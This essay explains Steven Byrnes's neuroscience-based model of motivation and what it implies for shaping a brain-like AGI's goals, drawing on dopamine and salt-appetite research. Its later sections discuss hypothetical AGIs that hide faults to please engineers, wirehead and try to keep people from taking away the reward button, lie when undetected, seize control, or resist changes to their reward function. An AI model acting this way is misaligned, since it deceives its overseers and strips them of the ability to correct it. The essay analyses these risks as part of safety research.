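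The competing model closest in form to Byrnes's second route is *Reward Bases*, a 2024 model that learns a separate value for each type of reward and weights it by the animal's current need. When an animal has had its fill of one food, the weight for that food drops, and so does the value of every cue for it. The main difference is that the brain learns to predict types of reward in this model and innate reactions, such as salivation, in Byrnes's. The salt study can't distinguish between the two models either, because salt is a type of reward and also triggers reactions of its own.

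### The proposed circuit

Byrnes places most of his predictors in the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex, and in neighbouring areas made of similar cells. He estimates that the valence predictor takes up perhaps a fifth of these regions in rodents. The visceral predictors share small parts of the amygdala, the lateral septum and the shell of the nucleus accumbens (the lower front part of the striatum). Their outputs go to the hypothalamus and brainstem, and dopamine neurons carry teaching signals back to the predictors.

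Byrnes expects the central amygdala to contain dozens of small groups of cells, each with a genetically fixed target and its own teaching signal, which comes from roughly the same place as that target. The cells for goosebumps, for example, would be in the same spot in everyone.

Byrnes cites a 2023 study by Lischinsky and colleagues, which found that two groups of amygdala cells with different embryonic origins responded in very different circumstances and connected to different cells downstream. That supports innate output channels, but it doesn't show that each group has its own teacher. In a 2025 experiment, *Wanting what hurts*, researchers stimulated central amygdala neurons in rats whenever the rats touched a rod that shocked them. The rats came to climb over a barrier to reach the rod, and sought out smells and sounds associated with the shocks. Activity in this area can evidently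 make a painful object attractive, which is consistent with innate circuits turning its output into valence. But the experimenters stimulated many cells together, so the result provides little evidence about dozens of separate channels.

For the teaching signals, Byrnes relies partly on a 2020 review by Verharen and colleagues, which discusses dopamine neurons that fire in bursts when something unpleasant happens. These neurons reach five regions. Byrnes places visceral predictors in four of them and explains the fifth, the tail of the striatum, differently. Such a burst could be the correction that the freezing predictor gets after a shock, but dopamine neurons may also burst because an event is new or striking. The burst would support Byrnes only if it shrank as the freezing predictor became accurate.

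In July 2024 Byrnes removed much of the anatomy from the fifth post because it was wrong, writing that he had been "really confused about lots of things in 2022". He also stopped relying on a 2019 study by Engelhard and colleagues, one of his main pieces of evidence that dopamine neurons differ from one another, after Nathaniel Daw persuaded him that its results had another explanation. He now says his evidence for the anatomy isn't very solid either way, though he feels strongly that the broad picture is right.

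The arrangement is easier to see in fruit flies. In the mushroom body, a part of the fly's brain, about 2,000 cells on each side carry information about smells and other things to a much smaller number of output neurons. The output neurons define separate compartments, and each compartment has its own kind of dopamine neuron, which changes the connections there. This closely resembles a row of Byrnes's predictors. But flies and mammals last shared an ancestor about 600 million years ago, and Byrnes treats a common origin for the arrangement as possible but not established.

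*Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* (Jiang and Litwin-Kumar, 2021) simulates this circuit with 20 output neurons and 20 dopamine neurons, and optimises the wiring for conditioning tasks without specifying in advance what the dopamine neurons should signal. The networks learned extinction and second-order conditioning only when output neurons could influence dopamine neurons. That agrees with Byrnes's view that a predictor's output has to return as a teaching signal. However, the simulated dopamine neurons responded to a mixture of things, and a familiar error signal for reward appeared only in their combined activity. So differences among real dopamine neurons don't show that each one teaches a separate reaction.

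### One teaching signal or many?

The standard account is that dopamine neurons signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) reviews this account and its limits. At first, unexpected juice produces a burst of firing. Once a light reliably comes before the juice, the burst occurs at the light instead, and if the juice then fails to arrive, firing drops. The error in temporal-difference (TD) learning follows the same pattern. In many models, the brain sends this single error signal everywhere.

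Byrnes accepts that dopamine carries an error signal for valence, and he adds a separate error signal for each visceral predictor. If he is right, dopamine neurons that supply different areas should sometimes signal errors in opposite directions at the same time. Blocking the dopamine supply to one small area should also prevent the animal from learning one reaction without affecting the others. If the signals rose and fell together everywhere, that would be evidence against his model.

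Byrnes considers a 2024 model by Lee and colleagues the closest published theory to his own, though far from a perfect match, and cites it for the valence circuit. In their model, dopamine neurons calculate errors about the same reward from different features of the situation, depending on which parts of the cortex send them input. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* (Pan-Vazquez, Sanchez Araujo and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence for this from mice that learned to turn a wheel when a pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen. Dopamine signals grew in all three recorded parts of the striatum as the mice learned. But in one part, the dorsomedial striatum, dopamine responded to patterns on the side of the screen opposite the recorded side of the brain before the mice had received any reward. Mice with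 stronger early responses later learned more about that side of the screen.

So dopamine neurons don't all send the same signal. But Byrnes's visceral predictors must predict different things (one predicts freezing, another cortisol), whereas all the errors in Lee and colleagues' model concern reward. The mouse experiment supports specialised inputs but doesn't settle whether separate innate targets exist.

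Changes of flavour are a problem for both the standard account and Byrnes's. Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors*, gave rats chocolate or vanilla milk, which the rats liked equally. When the flavour changed unexpectedly but the amount stayed the same, dopamine neurons fired more, and the extra firing faded over later trials. A pure reward prediction error would have been zero. Byrnes's separate teaching signals could explain the extra firing if the two flavours set off different innate reactions, but it is very unlikely that evolution provided a signal specific to chocolate.

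Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, report that the pattern of activity across a group of dopamine neurons carries information about what the unexpected thing was, which suggests that the neurons don't just signal surprise. Byrnes has argued that dopamine can't teach the brain to predict sensory content in detail, because there are too few kinds of dopamine neuron for the number of things an animal can perceive. In his view, the cortex learns such things from its own errors, and dopamine at most permits the change. The flavour results are some evidence against that view.

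### Dopamine and the body's needs

Dopamine also responds to bodily need, as Byrnes's second route requires. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) played six rats a tone, then gave them sugar solution on three-quarters of trials and salt solution on the rest. Normally, salt pushed dopamine activity below its resting level. When the rats were short of salt, salt caused a large peak, higher than the peak for sugar. But blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not reduce the rats' appetite for salt, so the researchers concluded that the switch must arise elsewhere. Byrnes would say that it arises in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and that dopamine signals the result.

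The rats in that experiment were tasting the salt, so the response needn't have involved a learned prediction. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) explains such responses by defining reward as how much closer a drink brings the body to its ideal salt level, so the same mouthful rewards a salt-depleted animal but not one that has enough. But in the paper's simulations, the value of choosing a drink changes only after the animal has drunk it, which would be too late to explain the response to Robinson and Berridge's lever.

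Evidence about cues is therefore more useful. Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that neurons produce after being active, in separate groups of rats. The salt lever and salt deficiency together raised Fos by more than 450% in the midbrain area that contains many dopamine neurons. Dayan and Berridge report no significant rise from deficiency alone. Zhang and colleagues describe recordings from the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the nucleus accumbens. Once the rats were salt-deprived, neurons there began to fire as strongly to a tone that signalled salt as to one that signalled sugar, before the rats had tasted salt in that state.

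*Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (Robke, Arbab and colleagues, 2024) reports the effect in the opposite direction: when rats had eaten their fill, a food cue immediately triggered less dopamine release, without any new pairing of cue and food. All these results show need and learned prediction combining immediately. Byrnes's model allows for that, but so do *Reward Bases* and the formula with κ.

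### Does dopamine follow TD learning?

Researchers still dispute whether dopamine follows TD learning, even for reward. In the simplest version of TD learning, the dopamine burst should move back from the reward to the cue in small steps. In 2022, Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues reported this gradual shift in mice. Byrnes's circuit can produce either a gradual or a sudden shift, depending on how much of the context persists from cue to reward. The finding therefore supports TD learning in general more than his version of it.

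Also in 2022, Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed that dopamine helps animals learn by looking back. When something important happens, the animal works out which cues came before it more often than chance would explain, and so might be causes. They reported results from several experiments in mice that fitted this idea better than standard TD learning.

Lechen Qian, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues tested the two views in 2025 by giving mice extra rewards between trials. The dopamine response to the original cue fell when the extra rewards came without warning, but not when another cue preceded them. A TD model explained this difference once it included a suitable representation of the time between trials, but the backward-looking model did not. The result favours the kind of learning Byrnes assumes for valence, but the experiment didn't test whether freezing, salivation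 and cortisol each have their own teaching signal.

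## What does the model imply for shaping the motivations of a brain-like AGI?

In Byrnes's model, the predictors behind involuntary conditioned reactions, such as a dog salivating at a tone, also help determine what an animal wants and how it acts on those wants. He expects the same of a brain-like AGI.

### From a score to a decision

A decision starts with a thought in the cortex, such as "I'm going to eat some sweets". The Thought Assessors score it, and the one for sweet taste gives a high score before anything sweet has reached the mouth. The Steering Subsystem combines the scores with what its own senses detect, such as pain or hunger, and sets the valence. If the valence is very positive, the thought gets stronger, can start moving muscles, and leads to further thoughts. If it is very negative, the cortex discards the thought and generates another.

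One of the scores is a guess at the valence. The Steering Subsystem overrides this guess when its own senses or the other scores warrant a different valence, as Byrnes thinks happened in the salt-deprived rats.

Byrnes thinks animals compare plans partly by having one thought after another. Suppose someone on the way to the gym thinks of going to a café instead. If the new thought has higher valence, it stays, and otherwise the gym comes back to mind. He argues that the brain can't hold both thoughts at once, because each is a pattern of activity across most of the cortex. Brain recordings published by Adam Johnson and David Redish in 2007 suggested that rats at a fork in a maze imagined first one path and then the other.

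### From a first taste to a plan

Byrnes uses prinsesstårta, a Swedish cream cake he had eaten once, two years earlier, to illustrate how a desire forms. Before the first bite, he would have said the cake would be good, but his predictors predicted only a mild reaction. Then taste signals reached his brainstem and triggered a strong reaction. The predictors were corrected while he was thinking of himself eating this cake, so they learned to respond to that idea. He thinks mainly the valence predictor matters for longer plans.

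In his account, daydreaming about the cake now has slightly positive valence, thinking of a possible way to get one has more, and deciding to ring the bakery has more still. The cortex tends to keep whichever thought has the higher valence, so the person goes from daydreaming to planning and then decides to ring the bakery.

In an earlier version of Byrnes's account, the valence of a thought depended on how strongly it activated the idea of eating the cake. A reader objected that vividly imagining the cake activates that idea far more than looking up a cash machine in order to buy eggs and milk, even though looking up the cash machine is more likely to lead to cake. Byrnes rewrote the passage in January 2026, and now supposes that some signal in the cortex distinguishes workable plans from fantasies, since people can tell them apart, and that the valence predictor learns early in life to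 give plans a higher valence. This is plausible, but he admits that he has no rigorous model of this step, which is needed to turn a liking into a goal.

Other predictors can interfere with a plan. If he feels sick when he rings the bakery, the thought of ordering the cake slightly raises the prediction of eating, and the Steering Subsystem responds with negative valence. Ordering then feels unpleasant, even though he knows he will be well when the cake arrives next week. He may order it anyway, perhaps by thinking of himself as a person who plans sensibly, a different thought that gets different scores.

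### What designers would control

The programmers of a brain-like AGI would write the part that the genome specifies in an animal. They would choose what the predictors predict, what triggers the corrections, and how the Steering Subsystem combines the scores.

Byrnes thinks simply adding up the scores would probably be a mistake. Suppose one plan scores 9 for helpfulness, 9 for honesty and 9 for avoiding harm, while another scores 40, 0 and 0. The totals are 27 and 40, so the AGI would choose the second plan, which is dishonest and harmful. If each score could contribute at most 10, the totals would be 27 and 10, and the AGI would choose the first plan. Byrnes suggests using diminishing returns of this kind, or requiring a minimum for each score.

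Programmers could also change the rule while the AGI was running. If a plan scores 8 for curiosity and 2 for following human norms, its average is 5 when both count equally. If norms count for 90%, the average falls to 2.6. The plan would immediately become less attractive, however long the AGI had been pursuing it, just as cake becomes less attractive to someone who feels sick. A simple game-playing AI that has no model of the game changes its behaviour only gradually when programmers change its reward.

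Programmers would have less control over which thoughts get which scores, because the AGI would learn those associations. They could limit what each predictor can learn by choosing its inputs. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that precedes a shock and to feel sick at a taste that precedes vomiting, but they don't easily learn the reverse pairings. Byrnes suggests that the predictor for nausea may receive signals about taste but not about sights and sounds, while the predictor for freezing may receive signals about sights and sounds but not about taste.

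Programmers would also choose the AGI's early training. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes compares this to a childhood. Parents often shape a child's behaviour at home, but then the child moves to a distant city and adopts whatever habits work there. An AGI that never stops learning would do the same, so he thinks its reward function and the real world would matter more in the long run than its early training.

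### One reward, several possible desires

Byrnes says that, to a first approximation, whatever thought is active when a correction arrives gets the credit. Someone who unexpectedly wins a prize may come to value hard work or the lucky underwear they were wearing.

Suppose an AGI repairs a computer program, and an engineer presses a button that delivers a reward of 10. With the learning rate of 0.5 used earlier, the weight of the thought the AGI is having at that moment rises from 0 to 5. If the thought is "the program works now", the AGI starts to want working programs. If it is "the engineer is pleased", the AGI starts to want engineers to be pleased, and it might hide a fault to please them.

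More rewards may not correct the second AGI. Once the thought of a pleased engineer fully predicts the reward, it blocks the thought of a working program from gaining value, as the tone blocked learning about the light in Kamin's experiments. Byrnes describes credit assignment as "finders keepers" for this reason. Testing the AGI on faulty programs would help only if the engineer noticed the faults. Otherwise the engineer would be pleased and press the button, which would confirm what the AGI had learned.

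The AGI might also have been thinking about the button. It could then come to want the reward signal itself, which AI researchers call wireheading. The term comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through a wire. Byrnes considers this dangerous because such an AGI would expect people to take the button away and might try to stop them.

### What the salt study seemed to promise

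In 2020, Byrnes presented the salt study as a hopeful example for AI, because an innate rule had given rats a suitable motive in a bodily state they had never been in. He suggested that programmers might do something similar for an AGI by adding a module that learned to recognise what the AGI was thinking about and rewarded it for thinking about the right things. He didn't know whether this was a good idea but thought it deserved attention.

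Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in a comment that evolution had selected only for reproductive success, yet rats have no concept of it. Instead, they have complicated machinery that makes them want things like salt. Yudkowsky argued that this looks simple and natural to people only because they have the same machinery, and that a programmer in natural selection's position would find the result bizarre.

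Byrnes answered that he and Yudkowsky were using different analogies. Yudkowsky compared evolution to a training process that produces the whole AI, whereas Byrnes compared the genome to code that people write. The objection is much weaker if people write the Steering Subsystem by hand than if they let an automated search find one. Another reader drew a narrower lesson that applies in both cases, which is that abstract goals may be hard to install in a brain. A direct desire for reproductive success would probably have helped our ancestors, but evolution didn't produce one.

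Byrnes has since marked the 2020 post as deprecated, saying it has kernels of truth but also many mistakes, and he refers readers to his 2024 piece. He had wrongly written that the thought of salt was rewarding in itself, which would mean a rat could get rewards by daydreaming. He had also described the rats as carrying out a plan to get salt, although nibbling the lever did nothing. He hadn't known about the experiments on incentive learning.

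The 2024 account keeps the innate rule, but in rats the rule mostly applies to what is about to happen. That weakens the original hope, because a motive that appears by itself for a mouthful of salt eight seconds away is poor evidence that one would appear for a plan lasting years. Byrnes suspects that visceral predictions reach further ahead in humans. If so, an AGI could presumably resemble humans more than rats in this respect.

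### Why "human flourishing" is harder than salt

The innate rule also depends on the tongue, which sends the brainstem a signal every time salt arrives. This signal trains the predictor whose output the rule uses. Programmers could easily write a rule that gives positive valence to any thought with a high predicted score for human flourishing. But no sensor detects human flourishing, so nothing would train the predictor to produce that score.

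In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that the genome faces the same obstacle. Since it can't specify where the brain will store a learned concept such as death, it can't build a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes people afraid. People born blind also care about other people, even though they develop a very different layout of concepts, which is evidence against a circuit that finds concepts by their positions relative to each other. Turner at first put the chance that the genome can access several such concepts at about 4%. In October 2024 he raised it to 30% because of gradient routing, a training method that confines what a neural network learns about a topic to a chosen part of the network.

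Thought Assessors solve part of Turner's problem, because the innate circuit only has to signal when salt arrives, not find the concept of salt in the cortex. But this works only for events that innate circuits can detect and that an animal can experience repeatedly, so it doesn't work for the animal's own death.

For an AGI, Byrnes proposes that people supply the missing signal. The AGI would watch YouTube videos in which people had marked, second by second, the moments that show human flourishing, and these labels would train a predictor. Programmers would then stop training the predictor and use its output to set the AGI's reward. He also suggests predictors for honesty, for avoiding harm and for the task at hand, such as designing a better solar panel. Another 30,000 predictors, one for each word in the dictionary, would not affect the AGI's choices but would help people see what it was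 thinking about.

In a reply to a reader, Byrnes called the plan for human flourishing "lousy" but gave it a more than zero chance of working. One difficulty is that the videos show other people. After learning from a video of Alice deceiving Bob, an AGI might come to dislike deceiving people itself, which is what its programmers want. But it might instead come to dislike all deception, including by people. That AGI might try to take control to stop people from lying, and Byrnes would want to shut it down before it did.

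Another difficulty is that the predictor would stay fixed while the world changed. A powerful AGI that looked for the closest match to its old idea of flourishing might stop society from developing any further, or replace people with endless copies of The Sims, a video game about simulated households. Programmers could give negative valence to any thought that was too unlike the training examples, but then the AGI might do nothing. Byrnes expects that the programmers would then reduce its caution until it did something useful, by which point it might no longer be safe. He knows of no good plan for giving an AGI a chosen motivation, and says that nobody else has one either.

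### Would an AGI resist having its reward function changed?

If the first attempt at shaping an AGI's motivations went wrong, programmers would want to change its reward function. The AGI's predictors would have no experience of such a change, and one reader asked Byrnes whether the AGI would therefore be indifferent to it.

The idea came from Byrnes's example of cocaine, which he has never taken. He knows it would cause intense feelings, but he feels little at the thought of taking it, because his predictors learn from experience and barely respond to what he reads. An AGI might similarly understand that a new reward function would end its current projects, without that thought affecting its valence.

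The reader then objected that they expected an AGI to accept only changes to its reward function that served its existing goals. An AGI that wants to win a video game will avoid a powerful enemy even if it has never lost to one. It only has to value winning and understand that the enemy would prevent it. Similarly, if it values some outcome and understands that a new reward function would make it stop pursuing that outcome, it has a reason to prevent the change.

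Byrnes agreed that an AGI with goals about the future would, other things equal, want to control the button that changes its desires. This follows from his model, in which foresight comes from the content of a thought. Inexperience might keep the AGI from craving a reward it has only heard of, but it would not make the AGI indifferent to losing what it already wants. People's ability to change the AGI's desires instantly is useful only if the AGI lets them use it, and Byrnes says he has no good plan for how to use it.

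### Designing the reward function

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes complains that researchers have mostly studied how an AI can maximise a reward and rarely what the reward should be. He estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning (RL), in which an AI learns from rewards, has only a few paragraphs on choosing the reward. Yet a small change to the reward can greatly change what the AI learns to do. If programmers had reversed the signs of the rewards for AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, it would have become very good at losing. In January 2026, Byrnes added reward function design to the research he recommends, with a priority of four stars out of five, or five for work aimed directly at making AGI safe.

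His main example of the difficulty is lying. Penalizing lies in practice means penalizing getting caught, because the reward function can't respond to a lie that nobody detects. Suppose that in the learning rule used earlier, each detected lie brings −10 and each undetected one brings 0. The weights that fit both are −10 for lying and +10 for knowing that no one can check. These add up to zero when the AGI knows that no one can check, so it has no aversion to lying in that situation.

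*Reward function design*, a companion piece, looks for a solution in human compassion. Byrnes proposes that the brain has a predictor that learns to recognise other people, using innate detectors for things like faces and voices. It learns only when those detectors indicate that someone is present, but it responds to thoughts about people even when nobody is there. Someone can therefore feel sorry for a friend who is far away, and the friend's absence doesn't extinguish the response. An AGI's predictor for lying might similarly learn only from cases where its programmers knew the truth. It would still have to generalise from those cases to new kinds of lies, a problem Byrnes doesn't claim to have solved.

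The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who wrote the Asterisk article on Byrnes's work, agrees that the brain's training signals are a good place to look for ideas. In young songbirds, for example, dopamine neurons signal whether a note came out closer to or further from a remembered song, so the reward depends on something the bird has learned. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. Marblestone thinks that any brain-like AGI would need a Steering Subsystem, and also something like Thought Assessors if it was to use learned concepts. He suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts.

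His endorsement is qualified. He calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and expects that testing it would take very large brain-mapping projects. Even if we fully understood how the human brain steers itself, that understanding might not apply to a superintelligent machine. If large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, turn out to be enough for AGI, he thinks Byrnes's model has little relevance to AI safety.

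### Do lessons from language models carry over?

Byrnes's warnings are about AIs that choose their actions through RL and by searching through possible plans. *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* excludes today's language models from this category because they get most of their abilities from imitating human text. Byrnes thinks imitation makes them fairly good at following instructions in a common-sense way, but also limits their ability to work out things that people haven't. Neither would be true of an RL agent, so he argues that success in making chatbots behave is little evidence of whether a brain-like AGI would.

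Byrnes expects AI developers to return to RL agents because people learn new skills efficiently. A person can learn to drive in about a week, he says, whereas self-driving cars took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. Readers replied that learner drivers already have years of experience of the world, and that engineers spent a century adapting roads and cars to human abilities.

In January 2026, Byrnes wrote that the language models of the time fell "wildly, comically short" of founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. By December 2026, AI agents often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had solved several famous open problems in mathematics. Running a company alone for years is still a much longer task, but the mathematical results are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can't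 get far beyond what people have already worked out.

The best reply to Byrnes is a long comment on *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. Language models first learn from text and are then trained further with RL. The commenter argues that a model learns many possible ways to behave from the text, and that RL then selects among them and is the main reason the model behaves well. The reward often comes from another language model, which judges answers against a written set of principles. This is very different from a brainstem signal, but developers still have to ask what the reward actually encourages, so the commenter thinks Byrnes's ideas apply to language models too.

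A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence) adds that RL makes up a growing share of the models' training, which should make Byrnes less sure that imitation explains what they can do. The commenter also suggests, more hopefully, that an AI that starts by imitating people might keep human-like goals even as RL makes it far more capable.

Byrnes accepts part of this. In *Reward function design*, he says that his argument about undetected lies would apply equally to future language models if their abilities came overwhelmingly from RL. In another comment, he writes that his argument about training doesn't apply perfectly to today's models and applied even less to earlier ones. He therefore expects the difference between language models and RL agents to shrink, but doesn't expect human-like goals to survive the change without a technical breakthrough.
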